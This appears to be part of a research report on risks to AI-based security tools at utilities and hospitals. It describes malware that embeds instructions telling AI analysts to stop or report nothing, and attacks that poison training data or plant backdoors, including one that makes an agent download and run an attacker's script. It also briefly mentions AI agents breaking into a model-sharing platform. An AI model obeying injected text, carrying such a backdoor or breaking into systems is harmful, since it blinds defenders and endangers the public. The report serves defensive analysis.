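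Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI accepts the technical finding but not the broader conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he agrees that no model update will solve the problem. But he blames one arrangement, in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only an AI classifier to restrain it. On this view, an operator could separate those powers and keep the agent. The experiment tested only that arrangement, so it supports Mahammadli's narrower claim at least as well as the institute's advice to avoid defensive agents altogether.

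The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that it knew of no real attack using the technique. It mentioned a related demonstration by the security company Tenet, in which a false bug report in an error-tracking service misled coding agents 85% of the time. At a utility, the machine at risk would usually be an engineer's or security analyst's computer, not a PLC. How much further the attacker could get would depend on what that computer can access.

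### Malware that addresses its analyst

Real attackers have started to put instructions to AI models in their malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The program contained instructions for any AI model reading its code to drop its task and report no malware. The researchers tried the instructions on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and they failed on both. The program looked unfinished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

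SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a more elaborate example from a year later, spyware for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages. The messages copy the formatting of an AI analysis tool and report problems such as a lack of memory or an expired session, apparently to make the model stop its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the spyware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, but reports no test of whether the messages work on any real tool.

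Attackers can also try to make a model refuse to analyse a file. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis of malware that opens with text meant to confuse a model or make it refuse before it reaches the harmful code. According to the analysis, this could work on a careless system that feeds the start of a file straight to a model. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does, still work.

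These cases show that attackers intend to mislead AI analysts, but none documents a success. The newer texts are more interesting than the first because they can work just by making the model stop its analysis, without getting it to call the file safe. The result then depends on the operator's settings. The malware gets through if the system treats an unfinished analysis as "nothing found", but if the system sends every refusal or crash to a person, the injected text draws attention to the file it was supposed to protect.

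### How far the results apply to plants and hospitals

The experiments on AI analysts and agents used artificial logs, a simulated company, cloud accounts and a code library, and none took place in a working plant or hospital. The test closest to real operations is in *Poisoning the SOC*, by John Seymour of the software company Salesforce. Seymour catalogued which fields written by attackers survive the transfer into a SIEM system in live business use, then tested whether text in those fields reached and influenced the agents that read them. Seymour lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and misused tools among the possible effects, and distinguishes the realistic ones from the theoretical.

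A plant's process data consists mostly of numbers, so an attacker has few places to insert text. Injected text is more likely to enter through email, remote-access pages or the computers that engineers use to program controllers. An AI analyst that reads only process alarms should therefore be much harder to mislead with injected text than one that reads the whole company's logs, though false sensor readings could still deceive it.

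Hospitals probably give outsiders more ways to put text into logs. Patients can do it by typing into online portals, and visitors can do it by choosing names for the devices they connect to guest networks. If a hospital SOC used an AI analyst to combine these records with alerts from medical devices, the analyst would read text from outsiders alongside evidence about equipment such as infusion pumps.

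An operator can test its own exposure. Its staff could enter a harmless but distinctive phrase in a failed login and see whether the phrase reaches the model. They could then compare the model's summaries of the same simulated attack with and without a false explanation in the log. Canale's results suggest repeating the test with several explanations, including boring ones.

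## Attacks that arrive through suppliers, models and updates

An operator can test how its AI analyst reacts to text in its own logs, but checking what the model learned before purchase, or what the vendor's next update will contain, is much harder. A supply-chain attack exploits this by compromising something the operator already trusts, and one successful attack can reach many operators at once.

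### What goes into a defensive AI product

Suppose a water utility buys an AI analyst from a security vendor. The vendor probably licensed a base language model that another company trained on text from the public web, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on security examples. The product also looks up current threat reports, depends on open-source libraries, runs partly in the cloud and receives regular updates. A malware classifier usually has no base model, but its training files often come from collections that many vendors share.

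Several entries in the table are inferences.

| Part of the product | Who could tamper with it | What the operator would see | How far one compromise reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone whose web pages end up in the training data | Nothing until the planted behaviour appears | Every product built on a model trained on that data |
| Base model | An insider or intruder at the developer, or at a site that distributes the model | Normal test results | Every product built on that model |
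| The vendor's own training data | Anyone who uploads files to a shared collection; people who label the data | Normal accuracy, except on the attacker's own malware | All the vendor's customers, and those of other vendors that use the same collection |
| Threat reports | Anyone who can publish a convincing report | A confident but wrong answer that cites a source | Every organisation whose tools read the report |
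| Software libraries | An intruder with a maintainer's credentials | Normal output, perhaps with unusual outgoing connections | Everyone who installs the malicious version before its removal |
| Cloud service | An intruder or insider at the provider | Probably nothing on the operator's own network | Potentially every customer of the service |
| Updates | An intruder in the vendor's build system | A routine update with a valid signature | Everyone who installs the update |

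Operators may not know that a product contains AI. CISA and its partner agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to ask where the vendor hosts its models, whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features. They also want vendors to warn customers if they find any sign that the AI could give improper advice, which goes further than the usual duty to report software flaws.

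The agencies suggest a written policy on whether a vendor may train its models on the operator's data, mainly because that data can be sensitive. Poisoning is another reason for such a policy, because if a vendor trains a single model on data from all its customers, an intruder at one utility may be able to influence the model that protects the others.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor, like the one that Spelter and colleagues planted in a traffic classifier, changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd value in a file or a particular phrase in a log. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, express the attacker's aim as two conditions. *F* is the clean model and *F_b* the backdoored one, *X* stands for ordinary inputs and *X_b* for inputs with the trigger, and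 *y_b* is the answer the attacker wants:

F_b(X) = F(X)

F_b(X_b) = y_b

The first condition is the reason an accuracy test finds nothing, since on ordinary inputs the two models give the same answers. If a share *q* of the test inputs happens to contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

where *a* is the accuracy on ordinary inputs and *b* the accuracy on inputs with the trigger. In an invented example, a malware classifier is right about 98% of ordinary files but only 1% of files with the trigger. If no test file contains the trigger, the classifier scores 98%. If one file in 10,000 contains it, the score drops to 97.99%, and retraining a perfectly clean classifier can easily change its accuracy by more than that. A tester who knew the trigger would discover the problem at once, but only the attacker knows it.

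### How few documents can poison a language model

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoned documents as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough to poison a model.

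The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. They trained the other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on either half or twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each set-up three times.

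The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how improbable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly broken down.

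The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the normal training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one, but this did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack.

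An attacker could probably get 250 documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in such datasets.

They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This may matter more to a security vendor than the main result, because the vendor chooses its fine-tuning data but has no control over what went into the base model.

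The main experiment has two limits. First, the backdoor only made the model write gibberish. A SOC would notice if its AI analyst did that, so an attacker who wants to hide an intrusion needs a believable wrong answer instead. Second, the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into a product. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean data continued.

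### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only the data for this first stage. They then used clean data in three further stages to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one memorised command can make the agent do almost anything its permissions allow.

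The researchers compared two backdoor triggers. The first was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. With the second type of trigger, the attacker does not have to send the victim anything, because the victim's own files activate the backdoor.

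| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. The rate for a single attempt may be much lower. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt. That rate is still high for a defensive agent that handles hundreds of alerts a week.

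The poison worked best as ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Such prose is also harder to filter out of training data. Poison in the form of sample conversations reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the file-path trigger. Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and the poisoned models never produced the command on standard command-line tasks without a trigger.

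However, the strong results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. At 0.1%, the attacker has to plant roughly 500,000. Hu and colleagues tested their smallest dose, 2,500 documents, in only one training run, using the largest model and the rare-character trigger. The agent then produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. These documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. A similar amount of poison therefore reliably caused gibberish in a base model but rarely caused a harmful command in a finished agent, so the earlier study does not show that 250 documents can hijack a defensive agent.

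Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, attacks were more successful on larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned posts in public discussions that made models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of this effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion retained less than 15%. The results may differ because a general preference influences many ordinary answers, so later training can correct it, whereas clean training never activates a backdoor's trigger. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during training, so a comparison of sizes may depend on when researchers make it.

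### Poisoned files in shared malware collections

A malware classifier may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files. As Severi and colleagues explain, security companies often get them from platforms where anyone, including attackers, can upload a file. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) calls VirusTotal the security community's de facto central service for sharing malware. The labels come from the antivirus programs that scan each file, so an attacker can't simply upload malware and label it harmless.

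Severi and colleagues showed how an attacker could get around this:

1. The attacker takes harmless programs and adds an unusual pattern, or marker, to them.
2. The attacker uploads the programs, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless.
3. A security company trains its classifier on the collection, and the classifier learns that the marker is a sign of a harmless file.
4. The attacker adds the same marker to malware, which the classifier then lets through.

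Every label in the poisoned data is correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. The researchers trained classifiers on a public dataset of 600,000 Windows files, each described by 2,351 features such as its size and number of sections. They poisoned 1% of the files with a marker that used eight features. Of the malware that the clean classifier had caught, the poisoned classifier caught less than 3% once it carried the marker. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

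The attack is harder in practice because changing most of those features would break the program or be very difficult technically. Only 17 were practical to change. An attacker who used those 17 and had no access to the target classifier could still reduce accuracy on marked malware to about 55%. If the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous marker, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and by up to 40 with 4%.

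For a vendor that trains on 100 million files, 1% would mean a million uploads, which someone might well notice. It is unclear whether an attacker would need that many. The finding that a fixed number is enough concerns language models, and none of these studies tested it on malware classifiers.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defenders can filter out such files before training. The study used an isolation forest, a method also used for anomaly detection in plants, to remove unusual files. The table shows the results on data from 2018 with 1% poisoning, when the attacker put the marker in harmless files that resembled malware.

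| Values used in the marker | Marked malware that passed without the filter | Poisoned files the filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Values that often occur together in harmless files | 86.9% | 0% |
| Values from a typical harmless file | 42.7% | 0% |

The most effective marker was easy to detect, but an attacker who accepted slightly less success could avoid the filter almost completely. Success also depended on which files were poisoned. On data from 2024, at most about 17% of marked malware passed when the researchers poisoned harmless files at random, compared with up to 99% when they chose harmless files that resembled malware. Utomo and colleagues changed only the numerical descriptions of files and did not check that the altered programs would run, whereas Severi and colleagues built a tool that alters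 real Windows files.

An attacker can make the backdoor even harder to notice by having it hide only their own malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a backdoor that works only when the marker appears in the attacker's family of malware. A defender who tested the marker on other malware would see nothing wrong.

Shared labels can be wrong even without an attack. The 2022 study of VirusTotal found 190,000 files that closely resembled known malware but that no antivirus program had flagged. A classifier trained to treat these files as harmless would let similar malware through.

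Detectors that examine network traffic have a similar weakness. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) mentions attackers who upload a poisoned dataset to a public platform, imitate a genuine dataset's website or bribe the people who label the data. It describes backdoors in intrusion detectors as difficult to plant but potentially very damaging. None of these studies poisoned a commercial product.

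### False threat reports

Security teams share reports on new attacks, with details such as the internet addresses attackers use. An AI analyst can search these reports when it answers a question, so a false report can mislead the model without changing it. Text injected into a log can do the same, but it reaches only one organisation, while a shared report may reach hundreds. For example, an attacker might publish a report that links the address of a genuine maintenance service to a criminal group. Utilities whose AI analysts relied on the report might all block the service on the same day.

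Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *AuthRank* that a report on a new threat is especially hard to verify because there is little to compare it with. Attackers can also easily copy the format and style of genuine reports. The researchers therefore tried to judge information by its source rather than its content. Their method scores each report by how many other reports build on it, just as Google's original PageRank ranked web pages by the links to them, and then adjusts for the report's age and the author's record. On a standard set of general questions with planted falsehoods, this improved the accuracy of the answers by about 10 to 15%.

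They also tried it on five questions about known hacking groups. In one case, false reports claimed that the Russian group Cozy Bear was Chinese. The highest score was 0.92 among the genuine sources and 0.31 among the false ones, and the model answered correctly. It also answered three of the other questions correctly. For the last one, the search returned only false reports, all with low scores, and the model gave no answer.

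All of these groups already had plenty of genuine coverage, so the test shows little about new threats. Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring. An attacker who did might publish several false reports that support one another.

### Real compromises of trusted software

In the best-known supply-chain attack, which involved no AI, attackers put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. Investigators discovered this in 2020, and the US government identified the attackers as Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers received the signed updates. According to the White House, the attackers went on to exploit that access at only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

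Connecting cloud services can let an attacker who breaches one reach data in another. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat service for sales teams, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

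In March 2026, attackers used Trivy, a free security scanner, to deliver malicious code to its users. Trivy searches software for known flaws, and developers often run it automatically each time they build a program. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers first obtained an access token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used one of the remaining credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy automatically. Developers' systems then downloaded malicious code under version names the developers had trusted for years.

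The malicious code first copied passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. The real scan then ran as usual, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team contained the attack within about three hours, but the attackers still had access and published more malicious versions on 22 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded certain versions up to the early hours of 23 March might have had passwords and keys stolen.

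One of the victims was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program connect to many different AI models. The company behind it believes the attackers got in through Trivy, which it was using to check its software for flaws (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. Dream's *TeamPCP* (2026) puts the library's downloads at more than 95 million a month. If these were evenly spread, there would be about 88,000 in 40 minutes, although many would have been of older, safe versions.

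Dream, a security company, also reports that its competitor Mandiant had counted over 1,000 affected cloud environments by 24 March. The campaign was large enough that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued a warning, *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026). The attackers reached LiteLLM because it was checking its security, so in this case a defensive tool, though not an AI one, clearly created a new way in.

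LiteLLM strengthened its defences afterwards, but attackers compromised it again in October. LiteLLM (2026) reports that its release system built, signed and published a version containing malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running the attackers' commands. Customers who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid, because a signature shows who released software, not whether it is safe. In May, attackers had also published malicious versions of more than 170 other packages, including one from the AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM escaped that attack because it does not use Mistral's package.

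AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company found no evidence that they had altered any public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Organisations that updated slowly often escaped these attacks. Aqua's commercial product was unaffected because it uses older versions of Trivy and reviews each new one before adopting it. LiteLLM's official packaged version avoided the March attack because it specified the exact versions of other software to install. OT operators, who install updates slowly, may be similarly protected from malicious versions that are public for only a few hours. However, delay also leaves known flaws open for longer, and it would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, which went unnoticed for months.

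### What learning adds to the risk

Most of these dangers come with any software that has access to important systems. The attacks through Trivy and Orion did not depend on machine learning, and a conventional firewall with a malicious update would be just as dangerous. An accidental fault can have similar effects, as the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did. A utility that replaced its AI analyst with a conventional tool would therefore still face most of this risk, though it would perhaps rely on fewer libraries and cloud connections.

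Machine learning gives attackers a way to influence a product without breaking into any supplier. An attacker needs stolen credentials to change a software library, but anyone can publish a web page or upload a file that a developer may later use for training. The trained model is also harder to inspect than a conventional program. An engineer can compare a suspicious program with its source code, but nobody can read a model's millions or billions of numbers in the same way.

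A backdoored model also takes longer to repair than ordinary software. The Trivy team removed the malicious versions and directed users to earlier ones known to be safe. Earlier versions of a model may contain the same backdoor, so the vendor may have to find the poisoned data and retrain the model. If the poison was in the base model, the vendor has to wait for another company to do this.

Attackers repeatedly compromised ordinary software in 2026, including AI libraries, while backdoors in models are so far known only from researchers' experiments. An operator choosing an AI product today should probably worry more about stolen credentials than about a poisoned model. But the lack of known backdoor cases is less reassuring than it would be for malware, because malware usually leaves traces such as strange files and connections, while a backdoor leaves almost none until someone triggers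 it.

In both cases the damage depends on what the product is allowed to do, so a backdoor is more dangerous in a defensive agent than in an AI analyst. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands before they run more practical than relying on clean training data. This check doesn't require knowing the trigger.

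## What a deceived or disabled defence does to power, water and patient care

Disabling a detector or misleading an AI analyst causes physical harm only if someone also attacks the equipment and the remaining protections, such as a float switch or an operator who notices the problem, fail. A tool that can disconnect equipment is more dangerous because its error alone can stop a pump or a hospital's records system. The harm then depends on how well staff can manage without what was disconnected.

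### What a blinded detector adds to the risk

Once an attacker tries to overfill a water tank, the chance of success is roughly

P(overflow) = P(detector misses it) × P(staff miss it) × P(float switch fails)

where each probability assumes that the protections before it have already failed. In an invented example, the detector misses 20% of attempts, staff miss half of those, and the switch fails once in 100 times. An attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the attacker blinds the detector first, this rises to 0.5%. In a plant without a float switch, the same step raises the chance from 10% to 50%. Blinding the detector therefore adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk in one plant and 40 in the other.

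The real figures may be worse, because staff and the detector often rely on the same data. An operator who sees a normal level on the HMI and hears no alarm has little reason to go and check the tank. If staff miss everything the detector misses, every attempt succeeds in the plant without a switch.

### When the defence goes blind

In August 2003, a programming fault stopped the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and the operators did not realise it for almost an hour and a half. During that time three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees, and relays disconnected them. Other companies phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's screens looked normal. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

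A poisoned detector could leave operators in much the same position. But the missing alarms would have done little harm if the company had trimmed its trees, or if the regional coordinator's own monitoring had been working that afternoon. The relays spread the blackout by disconnecting one line after another, but they also protected lines and generators from damage that would have taken far longer to repair.

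Water plants usually have more time to respond. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone using remote access had raised the set point for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Investigators later could not confirm an intrusion, and an employee may have made the change by mistake, but in either case the operator's attention prevented harm.

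That operator would have missed an attacker who also falsified the screen and kept the detector from raising an alarm. The plant would still have had other instruments that measure acidity, and officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes. Staff who test samples by hand could have found the problem in that time.

A hospital's defences can detect an attack and still fail to stop it. In March 2021, antivirus software at Ireland's Health Service Executive detected attackers' tools on an infected computer, but it was set only to monitor, not block, and nobody acted effectively on the warning. More than six weeks later, the attackers released ransomware across the health service. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, though emergency care continued. An AI analyst tricked by a false cover story into closing the alert would have led to the same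 result. The remaining safeguard was clinicians working from paper records, who kept patients alive but could treat fewer of them.

### When the defence sends staff to the wrong place

In December 2015, attackers used operators' control screens to open breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. They also flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the outage, and damaged devices that connected the control rooms to substations. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

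If an AI analyst had named the wrong substations or attributed the outage to a storm, the crews would have set out later or gone to the wrong place. Crews at the wrong substation would have seen that the breakers were closed and moved on. An error like this would probably delay the return of power only by hours, provided the company still has enough people who can operate a substation by hand.

In a water plant, the more serious danger is false evidence that makes staff distrust a correct reading. If chlorine levels fall and the AI analyst reports a faulty sensor, the operator may book a repair for Monday while poorly disinfected water leaves the plant. A hand-held test at a tap takes minutes and doesn't depend on the network. Officials can also tell residents to boil their water before anyone knows the cause. Sabin reports that they did so in some American towns in the summer of 2026, after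 hackers affected water pressure. Such a notice protects people even if investigators are pursuing the wrong cause, but it doesn't help against most chemicals.

A hospital's AI analyst might wrongly trace suspicious traffic to a group of infusion pumps when it comes from an image archive. Staff would then take working pumps out of use while an intruder kept copying patient data. Nurses could fetch other pumps, and an engineer would find nothing wrong with the suspect ones. These measures protect treatment but not patients' privacy, which no manual fallback can restore once the records have been copied.

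### When the defence cuts off working equipment

In March 2008, a software update on an office computer led to the shutdown of a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer exchanged data with the control system, and restarting it after the update reset the data on both sides. The safety system treated the missing values as a loss of cooling water and stopped the reactor, which stayed off for two days. This was not dangerous, because the grid had other generators and stopping is the safe state for a reactor. But safety systems cannot always distinguish missing data from a real emergency, so an agent that cuts a connection in a plant may cause a shutdown without ordering one.

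The effect on a water plant depends on which connection the agent cuts. If it separates the PLC from the SCADA system, the PLC keeps filling the tank to its last set point, and staff lose only their view of it. If the tank's sensor and the pump's controller are at different sites and the agent blocks the link between them, the control loop stops working and the pump switches to the default that engineers chose. Stored water gives staff some hours to reach the site and run the pump by hand, but a long outage would be harder to manage this way.

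Faulty antivirus software has already disrupted patient care. In April 2010, an update from the security company McAfee caused its software to flag an essential Windows file as malware, and computers around the world restarted repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped admitting emergency patients without serious injuries. A single misclassification could have these effects because the software had permission to act on thousands of machines.

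Even a very accurate agent would make such mistakes regularly. A hospital's agent that handles 100 alerts a day and wrongly isolates a machine once in 1,000 alerts would make about 36 wrong isolations a year. Most would disconnect an office computer for an hour, but isolating the health-record server during a busy shift would delay treatment on every ward.

An attacker can also provoke an overreaction on purpose. An intruder who cannot access the pump's controller, but can make its traffic look malicious, might get a defensive agent to disconnect the controller, which the intruder could not have done without the agent.

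People can do similar things under pressure. After ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, the company itself stopped the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for about five days as a precaution. Its managers had time to weigh that decision, which they would not have if an agent acted within seconds.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike was an accidental test of what happens when privileged defensive software fails on many computers at once. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where it can watch and stop almost any program and where a fault can crash the whole computer. The update contained detection data that used a 21st input value, but the sensor supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed,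 and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check of the new data had missed the mismatch.

The company withdrew the data after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many could not start normally to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand.

Healthcare Brew (2024) reported that the outage shut down services and electronic medical records at hospitals across the United States. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled non-emergency surgery. A few days later, AHA (2024) reported that John Riggi of the American Hospital Association credited the recovery to a "massive and non-stop" effort by hospital staff.

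In a peer-reviewed study published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego compared internet scans of hospital networks from before, during and after the outage. Of 2,232 US hospitals, 759 (34%) lost at least one service. The researchers counted 1,098 failed services and classed 239 as directly related to patients, such as health records or fetal monitoring. They could not identify the purpose of more than half of the others, so the number of failed patient services may be higher.

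CrowdStrike rejected the findings, saying that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals used its product and that part of Microsoft's cloud had failed at about the same time. Some of the 759 hospitals may therefore have had a different problem. But outside scans only detect services that are reachable from the internet, so they would miss many computers on the wards. The study counted failed services and did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

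Although Falcon uses machine learning, the crash had little to do with AI. It came from a mismatch between ordinary code and its data. In some respects the accident was milder than an attack would be. CrowdStrike noticed quickly, explained what had happened and helped with repairs. An attacker who controlled the update channel could have waited until a crash would do more harm and destroyed data.

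### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 raised the question of whether hurried security work was now causing outages. The causes in the table come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
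| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Departures across the US, for over four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | US National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

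Officials linked only the NSA's outage to security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had stopped some systems from coming back up as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA mentioned only maintenance, which can include patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find the flaws in PHP, and that the urgent updates also caused some limited outages and delays elsewhere.

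Government officials and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own. The following week, it became public that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system, but no one has connected the breach to the outages.

AI therefore played an indirect part in the NSA outage. It found flaws, people rushed to repair them, and some systems failed after the repair. Nobody deceived a model, and no model switched anything off. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) attributes the broader run of failures to decades of underinvestment and postponed technical work. Both explanations may be right, since a neglected system is more likely to break when someone updates it in a hurry.

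The NSA's mission-critical systems kept working. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days and that, according to two sources, it did not harm intelligence work on the Middle East at the agency's site in Georgia. None of the organisations in the table runs a power grid, a water plant or a hospital. A utility that patched at the same speed would probably fare worse, because OT is hard to test and restart.

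### How intruders have disabled defences before

Intruders were switching off defences long before those defences used AI. On office networks, ransomware groups often obtain an administrator's account and use it to remove the security software or weaken its settings. Some exploit a flaw in a trusted driver, a small program with deep access to the computer, to stop the security software from running. Others avoid the software altogether. In a case that the security company S-RM described in 2025, the software blocked a group's ransomware, so the group launched it from a webcam that, like many devices in hospitals and plants, couldn't run any security software.

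In industrial systems, attackers have more often deceived or attacked the equipment that keeps a process safe. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators. Erba and Tippenhauer later found that the same replay trick was effective against several detectors.

The malware that cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016 included a tool to make protective relays stop responding. A coding error apparently kept the tool from working. If it had worked, lines could have carried damaging currents when engineers restored the power by hand. The intended damage would again have required both a disabled relay and a dangerous current.

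The most alarming case is Triton, malware that intruders installed at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. It targeted the safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Someone had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. A mistake in the malware caused an inconsistency that the controllers detected, and they shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. A working version would have removed the barrier that matters most when a detector fails. An explosion would still have required a second attack, on the process itself, or a chance fault.

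These intruders needed a great deal of access and skill. Authorised people can change or stop both security software and safety controllers, and intruders mostly misused that ability or exploited a flaw. A defensive AI tool has the same weakness in its administrator accounts and settings, and an attacker who already has those accounts doesn't need a poisoning attack.

### Attacks on water and power in 2026

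Many of the intruders who attacked American utilities in 2026 found controllers directly connected to the internet. In April, FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described attacks on devices including Rockwell Automation PLCs. The attackers tampered with project files, which hold a controller's program, and manipulated the data on operator displays (HMIs). Some PLCs stopped working properly as a result. False data on a display misleads an operator as much as a poisoned detector does, and the attackers produced it without tampering with an AI model.

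A larger wave of attacks in July reached more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on the 26th and 27th. The state's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change their water use (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems and said that all were operating safely (AP, 2026, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*). CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites sources who suspected hackers backed by Iran. CISA counted about 100 internet-exposed water systems among the targets that month (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*).

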